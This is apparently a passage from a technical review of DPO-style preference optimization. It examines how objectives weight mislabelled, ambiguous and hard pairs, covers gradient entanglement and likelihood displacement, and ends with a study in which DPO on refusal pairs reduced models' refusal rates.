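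Meng and colleagues measured a 6.4-point lead for SimPO over DPO, but the same released SimPO model is only 0.9 points ahead of the DPO models that Zhou and colleagues trained. The two DPO results therefore differ by 5.5 points, so an improvement of a few points over a single DPO baseline is weak evidence about a weight profile unless both runs are repeated under the same conditions.

Better labels can matter as much as a different objective. When Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model to label the training pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO's length-corrected win rate rose from 40.3 to 48.2 percent. Without the correction, DPO and SimPO then both had a win rate of 47.5 percent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) organises the field by preference model, regularisation and data, which reflects that the shape of the loss is only one of several choices.

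### FocalPO

FocalPO responds to the finding that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs. If the effort is mostly wasted, Liu and colleagues reason, training should concentrate on pairs that the model can already rank. They reverse the focal loss from object detection and multiply DPO's loss by p^g, which shrinks the loss on wrong pairs. (They write the exponent as γ, but g avoids confusion with SimPO's offset.) The gradient they publish simplifies to the weight:

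w = (1 − p) × p^g × (1 + g ln p)

At the setting Liu and colleagues use, g = 0.05, this curve peaks at a margin of about −2.2, where the weight is 0.71, compared with 0.47 at zero. They describe the curve as bell-shaped, with its highest weights at margins close to zero, but the peak would be at zero only if g were about 0.42, roughly eight times larger. FocalPO still gives mildly wrong pairs more weight than undecided or correct ones, and its main effect is to reduce the weight on extremely wrong pairs. Below a margin of −20 the weight becomes slightly negative, so training would push such a pair further in the wrong direction.

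With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FocalPO's reported length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 54.7 percent, compared with 48.2 percent for DPO and 53.7 percent for SimPO. With Mistral 7B, the reported rates were 22.5 percent for FocalPO and 20.6 percent for DPO.

The change in weights looks too small to explain 6.5 points. Relative to DPO, FocalPO multiplies the weight by 0.97 at a margin of +1, by 0.93 at zero and by 0.87 at −1. Optimisers such as AdamW mostly cancel the overall reduction of about 7 percent, leaving a shift of about 5 percent between neighbouring groups of pairs. For the Mistral runs, Liu and colleagues set β to 0.01, which probably keeps most pairs' margins between −1 and +1.

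Extreme errors lose more weight, with almost half gone at a margin of −6. But if 5 percent of the pairs had that margin and all the others were at zero, the extreme pairs' share of the total weight would fall from 9.5 to 5.5 percent. That could matter if most of them had wrong labels, and methods built for label noise are designed to deal with whether such pairs should get less weight. Otherwise, moving 4 percent of the total weight is unlikely to change a model drastically.

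Other explanations are at least as plausible. The DPO and SimPO scores match those in Meng and colleagues' paper to the decimal, which suggests that Liu and colleagues reused the published results or models. The runs may therefore differ in more than the loss. Before the correction for length, FocalPO leads by 2.3 points (49.8 against 47.5 percent), and Meng and colleagues report standard deviations of about 1.4 points for similar models. Much of FocalPO's larger lead after the correction therefore comes from the correction itself.

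Liu and colleagues also tested shifting the emphasis in each direction. Multiplying the loss by p^0.05, to favour correctly ranked pairs, did better than DPO. Multiplying it by (1 − p), to favour misranked pairs, did worse. The two factors differ greatly in strength, so this isn't a clean test. The second factor halves the weight at a margin of +1 and cuts it about 28-fold at +4, but raises it by only 13 percent at −2. The poor result may therefore mean that training still needs correctly ranked pairs, perhaps to keep their order while other updates change the shared parameters. It is weak evidence on whether DPO gives misranked pairs too much weight, because their weights hardly changed.

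## Should mislabelled, ambiguous and hard pairs get less weight?

Suppose three preference pairs all have a margin of −2, meaning the model ranks the answers in the opposite order to the label. In the first pair, the annotator clicked the wrong button. In the second, the answers are about equally good, so the label is close to random. In the third, the annotator correctly marked down a proof with a subtle gap that the model can't yet detect. An ideal objective would give the first pair no weight, the second very little and the third a lot. DPO gives all three a weight of 0.88, because its weight depends only on the margin.

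*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20 to 40 percent of preference labels are wrong or ambiguous. Methods for handling mislabelled, ambiguous and hard pairs either change how the weight depends on the margin or use additional information, such as raters' scores or the loss under a separately trained model.

### Correcting for wrong labels

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, applies label smoothing to DPO. It assumes that a fraction ε of the labels are wrong and sets the target to 1 − ε. With p = σ(m), the weight becomes 1 − p − ε.

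Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan's robust DPO, from 2024, starts from the same assumption. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes out its loss, in which L(m) is the ordinary DPO loss:

[(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

Robust DPO gives each pair a weight of 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε), so it raises every weight by a constant, whereas conservative DPO lowers them all by a constant.

Raising the weight of labels that may be wrong corrects the average update. For example, if 15 percent of the labels are wrong in a large set of similar pairs at a margin of zero, ordinary DPO gives each pair a weight of 0.5. The wrong labels cancel an equal number of right ones, which leaves an average update of 0.35 in the right direction. Robust DPO's weight of 0.71 restores the average to 0.5, the value for clean labels. Conservative DPO's weight of 0.35 leaves an average of only 0.25, so it limits the model's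 confidence without undoing the effect of the wrong labels.

The drawback of this correction is that Robust DPO's weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε). If the data contain fewer wrong labels than ε implies, nothing offsets this minimum weight, and margins keep growing.

ROPO (robust preference optimization) changes the shape of the curve instead. Liang and colleagues add a second term to the DPO loss, α times the probability the model gives to the order opposite to the label. Apart from the factor α, this term is the absolute-error loss again, with its weight of p(1 − p). The combined weight peaks near a margin of zero and falls as the model becomes more confident that the label is wrong. It falls only to 4α/(1 + α)² of its maximum, or about a quarter at their setting of α = 14.

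The table compares these weights on the four pairs used earlier, with ε = 0.15. It also includes Hölder-DPO, described below, at its default γ = 2. The last column is the confidently wrong pair's share of the total weight, ignoring signs.

| Objective | Example weight | m = +4 | m = 0 | m = −2 | m = −6 | Share at m = −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 − p | 0.018 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.998 | 42% |
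| Conservative DPO | 1 − p − ε | −0.13 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 41% |
| Robust DPO | 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 0.23 | 0.71 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 37% |
| ROPO | 4α(1 − p)(1 + αp)/(1 + α)² | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 13% |
| Hölder-DPO | γ(1 + γ)p^γ(1 − p)² | 0.002 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.00004 | 0.01% |

Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on three datasets and reversed a random 40 percent of the labels in some runs. The next table averages their reported win rates over the six combinations of model and dataset.

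| Method | No added noise | 40% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.3 | 55.3 |
| Conservative DPO | 59.9 | 52.6 |
| Robust DPO | 63.4 | 59.0 |
| ROPO | 74.9 | 73.0 |

Robust DPO beat ordinary DPO in all six cases with heavy noise and lost in all six without added noise, as expected, since its correction is right only for a particular error rate. Conservative DPO helped Llama but not Mistral.

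ROPO's large lead comes only partly from the weight, because the full method also discards high-loss pairs and generates replacements. In an ablation with Mistral on UltraFeedback under 40 percent noise, the new loss by itself raised the win rate from 82.7 to 86.3, and then discarding pairs raised it to 88.1. In these figures the change of loss contributes about twice as much as discarding, although Liang and colleagues call discarding the most effective part. Without added noise, the new loss lowered the win rate from 90.6 to 89.2.

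Used alone, the absolute-error term erases disagreement among raters on ambiguous pairs. If 60 percent of raters prefer one answer, DPO's ideal solution predicts 60 percent, while the absolute-error term pushes the prediction to certainty. This makes its solution immune to random label errors below 50 percent, but Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly to preserve the disagreement, noting that softer predictions could help avoid discrimination against minorities.

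### Making the influence of extreme errors vanish

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, apply a stricter test from robust statistics. An influence function measures how fast the trained parameters change as a small fraction of bad examples is added to a clean dataset. Apart from a factor for the curvature of the loss, it equals the average gradient of the bad examples at the parameters learned from clean data. An objective is redescending if this influence falls back to zero as an example becomes more extreme. A pair with a reversed label becomes more extreme as the model prefers the labelled loser more strongly, and in the limit m goes to −∞.

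If the gradients of the log-probabilities stay bounded, a mislabelled pair has bounded influence as long as its weight is bounded. DPO's weight approaches 1 as the error grows, so a reversed pair's influence is bounded but never vanishes. With ε = 0.15, the limit is 0.85 for conservative DPO and 1.21 for robust DPO. IPO does worse, because its squared loss makes the weight grow in proportion to the error, so a mislabelled pair's influence is unbounded. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* wrongly describes this influence as bounded, and recommends IPO for that reason when the rate of mislabelling is unknown.

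Fujisawa and colleagues also list Dr. DPO, a distributionally robust variant, as lacking the redescending property, but this looks mistaken. Differentiating the loss they print for it gives a weight proportional to p^(1/β′)(1 − p), where β′ is a setting of the method. This weight falls to zero for confident errors. The weight of KTO, which is not on their list, also falls to zero for these errors.

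Hölder-DPO replaces the divergence that DPO implicitly minimises with a family that is less sensitive to outliers. This multiplies a pair's influence by p^γ. The last row of the first table gives the weight for the version used in training. At γ = 2, that weight peaks at a margin of zero and is nearly zero for the pair at −6.

After training, the method flags the pairs with the lowest p as mislabelled. It sets the number of flagged pairs by estimating the error rate from the same probabilities, without clean data. The main test used 10,000 pairs of film-review continuations, scored by a sentiment classifier, with 40 percent of the labels reversed.

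| γ | Estimated error rate | Pairs flagged | Flagged pairs that were reversed | Share of all reversed pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2,503 | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 24% | 2,373 | 93% | 55% |
| 6 | 41% | 4,123 | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 44% | 4,380 | 79% | 86% |

The pair counts and the last column follow from the reported rates. At the default setting, nearly all the pairs the method flags have reversed labels, but it misses almost half of the reversed pairs. A setting of 6 finds most of them but also flags about 11 percent of the correct pairs. Choosing that setting requires knowing roughly how many labels are wrong, which the method is supposed to estimate.

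This test is easier than real data in one respect, because Fujisawa and colleagues removed pairs with nearly equal sentiment scores before reversing any labels. Their theory also assumes that an accurate model gives reversed labels almost no probability. Such a model would give a reversed near-tie a probability close to one half, so the method cannot detect it.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, where the true error rate is unknown, Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25 percent of labels were wrong. Removing the flagged pairs improved results for every objective tested, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original. But many of the flagged pairs involved requests that a model should refuse, where both responses supplied the information and the rankings were inconsistent. These pairs are closer to ties than to labelling errors, and a developer might prefer to add a refusal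 and relabel them instead of discarding them.

### Using a second signal for ambiguous pairs

A near-tie and a misclick can have the same margin, so an objective needs other information to treat them differently. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained five small reward models on overlapping parts of the Anthropic data and used the spread of their scores as the uncertainty u of each response. Their simplest scheme adds the chosen response's uncertainty to the margin and subtracts the rejected response's:

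w = σ(−m − u_chosen + u_rejected)

If both responses are equally uncertain, the two terms cancel, so an ambiguous pair keeps its full weight. The preferred scheme therefore multiplies each response's implicit reward by e^(u/τ), where τ sets the strength of the penalty.

Houliston and colleagues describe this as weakening the gradient for uncertain pairs, but their formula does so only late in training. The multiplier also appears in the gradient, where it acts like a larger β for that pair. At their middle setting, a pair of average uncertainty has a multiplier of 1.3. Its effective weight is 0.65 at the first step, compared with 0.50 in ordinary DPO, and 1.21 at a margin of −2, compared with 0.88. The weight falls below DPO's only when the margin exceeds about 1.1. The scheme mainly limits how far the model eventually moves on uncertain pairs, and it increases the push on those the model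 ranks wrongly.

The results are encouraging but slight. With GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), the mean reward on 500 test prompts was 0.099 with the multiplier and −0.001 with DPO, which had barely improved on supervised fine-tuning's −0.026. On the 50 prompts with the most uncertain responses, the mean reward was −0.083 with the multiplier and −0.271 with DPO. The reward models that supplied the uncertainties also scored the outputs, and they ranked only 67 percent of test pairs correctly.

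*GapPO*, by Chang, Sun and colleagues, instead uses raters' scores, multiplying each pair's weight by the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. A pair scored 4.8 and 1.2 then counts 12 times as much as one scored 3.2 and 2.9, before any effect of the margin. Chang and colleagues report that this method beat SimPO, IPO and two other objectives on UltraFeedback with three models of up to 7 billion parameters.

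*Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* motivates its method with the claim that existing objectives give every pair equal gradient weight. DPO's weight does ignore the size of the quality difference, but it depends on the margin, so the weights are not equal after the first step. The result can be worse than equal weighting. In an example from the paper, a model gives the correct order a probability of 50 percent on a pair with a large quality difference and 8 percent on a near-tie. The weights are 0.50 and 0.92, so the near-tie gets 65 percent of the total. Multiplying each weight by the pair's score gap (3.6 and 0.3) would cut the near-tie's share to 13 percent.

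A score gap can't identify every bad label. If a rater confuses the two answers or believes a confident falsehood, the gap may be large, and the multiplier then amplifies the error. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that when large gaps do help, it is mainly because those pairs tend to have better chosen responses. They found that improving the chosen responses consistently helped DPO, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference.

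This suggests another use for near-ties. A pair of equally good answers gives little information about which to prefer, but either can serve as an example of a good answer. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on separate sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and found that results worsened as the score gap shrank. They then trained with DPO on the pairs with larger gaps, followed by supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps.

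On AlpacaEval 2, this raised the length-corrected win rate from 9.4 percent with ordinary DPO to 14.4 percent. Continuing with DPO on the small-gap pairs, or dropping them, gave a lower rate. But the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, fell from 20.4 to 16.6 percent. The method also depended on a narrow definition of a near-tie. When Pang and colleagues extended the supervised stage to about half the data, the AlpacaEval 2 rate dropped to 3.8 percent.

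### Pairs that models learn last

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that some correct pairs also do harm because they are too hard for the model. They first tested whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair. For each of 300 held-out UltraFeedback pairs, they recorded the training step after which the implicit margin stayed above 0.4. They repeated this in 40 runs, using four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and ten subsets of the training data for each. The models learned the pairs in a similar order across runs, despite the different data and random seeds.

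Checking every pair after every step takes a lot of compute, so they ranked the full dataset with a measure that needs less. They split the data in half, trained a model with DPO on each half and computed its loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged the losses for each pair. The average loss correlated at 0.92 to 0.93 with the average learning step. A model can memorise a wrong label during training, which makes the label look easy when judged by the training margin. The held-out loss avoids this problem because the scoring model never trains on the pair it scores.

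Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, discards the half of UltraFeedback with the highest held-out loss and trains on the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate rose from 12.5 to 28.9 percent for Mistral 7B and from 15.5 to 25.3 percent for Llama-3-8B. The paper's headline gain of 9 to 16 points comes from these results. The length-corrected gains were 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama. Selective DPO tends to favour longer answers, as they acknowledge.

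The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Gao and colleagues took their DPO scores from Meng and colleagues, and the length-corrected gain would be only 6.5 points against Zhou and colleagues' stronger Mistral run. The controlled runs by Gao and colleagues are better evidence. Across four models, adding the difficult UltraFeedback pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4 points on average, as judged by a reward model. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs, not from training in order of difficulty.

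Gao and colleagues then tested several explanations for the harm, using Mistral 7B and a smaller, more carefully curated dataset from Argilla:

- Reversing the labels of the hardest 40 percent of pairs didn't prevent the drop in performance.
- Mixing randomly chosen pairs into every batch didn't help, which counts against the idea that the model was forgetting the easy pairs.
- Raising or lowering the learning rate didn't remove the drop or delay it.

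The reversal test is good evidence that most of the hard pairs were not mislabelled, because reversing their labels should have helped if most were wrong. It doesn't rule out a large minority of wrong labels, since reversing the whole group also flips the correct ones, or near-ties, for which neither order is useful. UltraFeedback, where the harm was greater, contains known labelling errors. When Gao and colleagues reversed only the UltraFeedback labels that a separate reward model judged wrong, the length-corrected win rate rose by less than a point for both models.

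The best evidence that difficulty matters comes from comparing models of different sizes. Using Qwen2.5 models on the Argilla data, Gao and colleagues added pairs in order of difficulty and fitted a curve to the win rate. The curve peaked after 64 percent of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model and 81 percent for the 14-billion-parameter one. This is what one would expect if some pairs were too hard for the smaller model, since a wrong label stays wrong whatever the model's size. But the larger model may also be better at ranking pairs and so place more of the bad labels at the very end, which would move the peak later even if capacity played no part.

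### Discard them or keep them for a stronger model?

The argument for discarding hard pairs is that they take training effort and, in Gao and colleagues' runs, made the model worse. This agrees with the reasoning behind FocalPO. Later tests of Selective DPO gave mixed results. When Pang and colleagues compared it with DPO in five settings, its length-corrected win rate was higher in two and lower in three, including 3.3 percent against DPO's 19.5 percent on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A score that low looks more like a failed run than a fair test, but it still shows that the method doesn't automatically work in new settings.

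The same experiment on model size supports keeping the hard pairs. Filtering the Argilla data for the 3-billion-parameter model would discard pairs that the larger model could use, about a sixth of the dataset. So it makes sense to keep the pairs, store their difficulty scores and recompute the scores for each new model. Gao and colleagues found that a ranking from a 3-billion-parameter model helped a 7-billion-parameter model somewhat, but less than the larger model's own ranking did. If the trend continues, few correctly labelled pairs will be too hard for much larger models, and wrong labels will make up more of the pairs that still have a high loss.

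Some researchers go further and give misranked pairs extra weight. In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2026) amplify the gradient on these pairs and suppress it on correctly ranked ones. They report better ranking accuracy and better performance after training. This doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, because a pair can be misranked early in training and still be easy to learn, whereas Selective DPO removes pairs that stay difficult for models trained on other data. Extra weight could help the first kind of pair but not the second.

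### Separating noise from difficulty

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) comes closest to treating the cases separately within one objective. It splits each pair's weight between training on the label, training on the reverse, and pushing the margin towards zero as for a tie. The split depends on how far the pair's margin lies above or below a running average. A correctly labelled hard pair with a small positive margin may fall below that average and so wrongly count as evidence of a reversed label.

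When Cho and colleagues reversed 20 percent of the labels, a reversed pair had a higher reversal score than an unaltered one 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The tie score was less informative. On human-labelled data, it averaged 0.081 for unanimous pairs and 0.100 for pairs that most raters called a tie. PLC-DPO still produced better models than DPO, and its lead grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points when they replaced 30 percent of the pairs with exact ties. A method can therefore improve training without accurately identifying the bad pairs, so better results don't prove that it has identified them.

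*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) slightly perturbs the model's parameters and reduces the weight of pairs whose margins collapse. A fragile margin may indicate a bad label, but it could also mean that the model has only just learned a subtle distinction.

A cleaner experiment would get its labels from outside the model. Researchers could take the pairs with the highest held-out loss and have several careful raters judge them again without seeing the original labels. For code and mathematics, tests or proof checkers could settle many cases. This would sort the pairs into wrong labels, near-ties, and correct but difficult comparisons. They could then add the same number from each group to a common set of easy pairs and train models of several sizes.

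Wrong labels should hurt models of every size, and reversing them should help. Ambiguous pairs shouldn't help much in either order. Correct but difficult pairs should hurt a small model and help a sufficiently large one. Gao and colleagues reversed labels and varied model size in separate experiments, without knowing which labels were correct. Combining the two experiments and adding independent labels would show how much of the harm from high-loss pairs comes from bad data and how much from the model's limits.

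## When does a large weight push the model the wrong way?

Methods that reweight hard or noisy pairs assume that a larger weight on a pair moves the model further toward the labelled preference. With DPO, this holds only for the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. The weight multiplies two opposed gradients, one that raises the probability of the chosen response and one that lowers the probability of the rejected response. Both act on the same parameters, so each also affects the other response. A large weight on a correctly labelled pair can therefore make the chosen response less likely.

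### One weight, two gradients

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities, and C for the learning rate times β times the example weight. To first order, one step on the pair has these effects:

change in log π(w) = C × (‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

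change in log π(l) = C × (g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

The gap between them grows by C × ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. But the chosen response becomes less likely if the dot product exceeds ‖g_w‖², and the rejected response becomes more likely if it exceeds ‖g_l‖². The weight appears only in C, so it affects the size of both changes but not their signs. The table shows three hypothetical pairs with C = 1.

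| ‖g_w‖² | ‖g_l‖² | g_w·g_l | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 1 | +3 | −8 | +11 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

Doubling the weight of the middle pair would make its chosen response fall twice as fast. If the two gradients have the same length, the chosen response can't fall, because a dot product never exceeds the product of the lengths. The chosen response can therefore fall only if the gradients point in similar directions and differ in length. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was longer, in which case both responses fall.

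They trained two models on pairs of Reddit summaries. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both tended to rise with Mistral 7B and fall with Llama-3-8B, while the gap between them widened in both models. If the rejected response is dangerous, it is more worrying for both to rise than for both to fall. Objectives that add a separate reward for the chosen response's log-probability, such as SLiC-HF, consistently raised it. The extra term adds weight to g_w but not to g_l, so the dot product of the two gradients has to be larger before the chosen response's log-probability falls.

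### Tokens that both responses share

Much of the overlap between the gradients comes from text that the two responses share. Suppose the chosen response is "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected one is "Negative sentiment based on my judgement". At the first word, raising the chosen response and lowering the rejected one both make "Positive" more likely. After that, DPO raises "sentiment" following "Positive" and lowers the same word following "Negative". Yuan and colleagues assume that the model gives the shared words at least as high a probability in the chosen context as in the rejected one. The gradient at a token's logits scales with 1 − p, so the downward push on the shared words is stronger, and it carries over to the chosen response. If the shared ending is long enough, the losses on those words outweigh the gain at the first word.

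Their experiments with GPT-2 on such pairs matched this account. The probability of the chosen response rose only when the response was a single word, and it fell further when the shared ending was longer. The gradients for "Positive" and "Negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost identical. However, the dot-product condition for whole responses predicted a rise when the probability actually fell. The condition explains how a fall can happen, but this test gives little reason to trust its predictions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose.

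*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) tests the token-level explanation on a larger model with a newer method. It compares each rejected token's gradient with the gradient of the chosen response and with the average chosen gradient over the dataset, and penalises the token less when the match is closer. Under its formula, every rejected token keeps between 27 and 73 percent of its usual penalty, so the method also weakens the overall penalty on rejected responses. To separate the effect of gradient matching from that of a weaker penalty, Dutulescu and colleagues tried random and uniform token weights with the same mean, and both did worse.

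With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and about 209,000 pairs, the reweighted version averaged 41.99 over 11 benchmarks, compared with 41.02 for DPO. The difference was much larger at small values of β. At β = 0.002, DPO lost almost all of its performance, while the reweighted version averaged 47.82. This supports the idea that penalising shared content causes much of the performance loss in DPO training at small β, although benchmark scores don't show directly whether the chosen responses kept their probability.

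### Gradient imbalance

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute the problem to the large gradient on the rejected response. They find that the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected response's probability is π(w)/π(l) times as large as the derivative with respect to the chosen response's. If the rejected response is 100 times less likely than the chosen one, the loss is 100 times more sensitive to its probability than to the chosen response's. The ratio grows as training makes the rejected response less likely.

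But training changes probabilities only through the parameters. A small change in the parameters moves a response's probability in proportion to that probability, which cancels the extra factor. The two derivatives with respect to the log-probabilities are equal and opposite. Under Ma and colleagues' own theorem for DPO, the changes in the chosen and rejected scores are also equal in size. The ratio also reverses for any pair in which the model assigns the rejected response a higher probability, which was common in earlier measurements.

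A milder imbalance does exist at the token level. If the chosen tokens have a probability of 0.8 and the rejected ones 0.05, their factors of 1 − p are 0.2 and 0.95, so each rejected token gets a push almost five times as strong. The factor for rejected tokens grows as they become less likely, but it can't exceed 1.

Ma and colleagues also simulated a model with 100 possible responses. When they drew the training pairs uniformly, DPO's updates could be largest far from both the responses the model favoured and the ones people preferred. When they drew the pairs from the model itself, DPO behaved much like their stand-in for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The simulation suggests that rejected responses the model would rarely write are a particular problem, though it rules out entanglement by assuming that different responses have gradients at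 right angles.

### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) explains why pushing down an unlikely response can do harm. A step of size c that lowers one token's log-probability is a fine-tuning step in reverse. If that token has probability p, its logit falls by c(1 − p), and every other token's logit rises by c times its own probability, so the most likely token gets the largest boost. The table shows these changes for four tokens with c = 1, a much larger step than real training would take.

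| Token | Before | After lowering D | After lowering A | After raising C and lowering D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.595 | 0.610 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.280 | 0.174 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.213 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.003 |

Lowering D frees less than 0.01 of probability, yet A gains 0.10. Nearly all of that gain comes from B and C, which the update doesn't target. C loses over a third of its probability, even if it is a good answer. Lowering A, which the model often writes, instead spreads probability over all the other tokens.

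Ren and Sutherland prove that the probability of the targeted token always falls and that the probability of the most likely other token always rises. The probabilities of the remaining tokens are more likely to fall when the distribution is concentrated on a few tokens, as it usually is in a pretrained model, and when the targeted token was already improbable.

DPO's weight does little to protect the model from harmful updates at the start of training, when even a rejected response with negligible probability has a weight of 0.5. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, calls such responses "easy negatives" and argues that DPO often fails to shrink their gradients enough.

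If the chosen and rejected tokens follow exactly the same text, the boosts to the other logits cancel and the chosen token gains, as the last column of the table shows. Squeezing therefore requires the two pushes to act in different contexts, as they do once the responses have diverged. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this limit and leave the full interaction to later work.

To look for the effect in real models, they ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets, using Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They tracked the chosen and rejected responses along with paraphrases and unrelated text, all of which became less likely over a long run. But the total log-probability of the model's top choices at each position in the chosen response rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. This shows that the predictions became more concentrated, but not that the model came to favor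 one particular response, since the top choice can change during training.

Their remedy is a more direct test. Before DPO, they fine-tuned the model on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, so that DPO would no longer push down improbable text. The model was slightly worse at first, winning 47 percent of comparisons against one trained the usual way. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69 percent with ChatGPT as judge and 60 percent with Claude. The result fits the squeezing account, although the extra fine-tuning data could have helped in other ways.

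### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the chosen responses' average log-probability falls while the preference loss improves. This differs from misranking, since the chosen response often remains more likely than the rejected one. Squeezing is one possible cause of displacement, although some papers, including *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), treat the two as the same thing.

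Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, but Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. They first studied one-token answers to prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. After fine-tuning each model to give the preferred token, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the chosen token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

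| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
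| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Both tokens follow the same prompt here, so squeezing at the logits can't explain these falls. Yuan and colleagues prove that the chosen token's probability must rise in a case like this, but they assume that training changes only the last layer. In a full model, training also changes the hidden state, the vector from which the last layer computes the logits.

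A token's logit is the dot product of the hidden state and that token's vector in the last layer. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose that, along one dimension, "Yes" has the value +1, "No" −1 and "Never" −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" then moves the hidden state by −1 − (−2) = +1, towards "Yes". If the three probabilities start at 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, a step of size 1 changes them to 0.46, 0.53 and 0.01. The ratio of "No" to "Never" has risen, which lowers the loss, but both have lost probability to "Yes".

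### A score for finding the pairs responsible

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the hidden states at each token. Let a be the sum of the chosen response's hidden states and b the sum of the rejected response's. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is:

CHES = a·b − ‖a‖²

The score has the same form as the entanglement condition, but uses hidden states in place of full gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. Computing it takes one pass through the dataset and no training. The derivation treats hidden states as freely adjustable. It also sets a group of coefficients to 1 because they were mostly positive in the models tested.

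To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and trained models on separate sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. For every model, training on higher-scoring sets lowered the probability of the chosen responses more, and training on the lowest-scoring sets raised it. Neither the edit distance between the two responses nor the similarity of their final hidden states predicted the drops.

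The raw score also depends on length. Nearly all the dot products between hidden states are positive, so extra tokens add to a·b, and high-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response. The comparison with two rival measures didn't include a simple difference in length, so it doesn't show how much of the score's success comes from length alone. The safety experiments used a version of the score that divides by length.

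### Training on refusals that led to fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse dangerous requests more often. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal behaviour, and sampled two responses to each from the model to be trained. A separate judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. They ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a general reward model to choose between responses with the same label. They then trained with DPO on 85 percent of the prompts.

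On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent and Gemma's from 80.5 to 54.8 percent, with similar falls on the held-out prompts. The models were already fairly safe, so for over 70 percent of the prompts both responses were refusals. Most of the data therefore trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, a choice much like the one between "No" and "Never".

In some pairs neither response was a refusal, so the chosen response was itself harmful. These pairs alone could have caused the fall in the refusal rate, so Razin and colleagues also trained on each kind of pair separately. Training only on pairs of two refusals cut the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset did. This is the strongest evidence that the harm didn't depend on labelling any harmful answer as better. The model itself generated the responses, so unfamiliar text from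 another writer can't explain the fall either.

Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores raised the refusal rate instead. Training on less data could explain a smaller fall in refusals, but not a rise. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs had a similar effect, but keeping more made refusals fall again. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses also prevented the fall, but it raised refusals less than filtering did. DPO on human-labelled responses from a varied set of models did not cause displacement.

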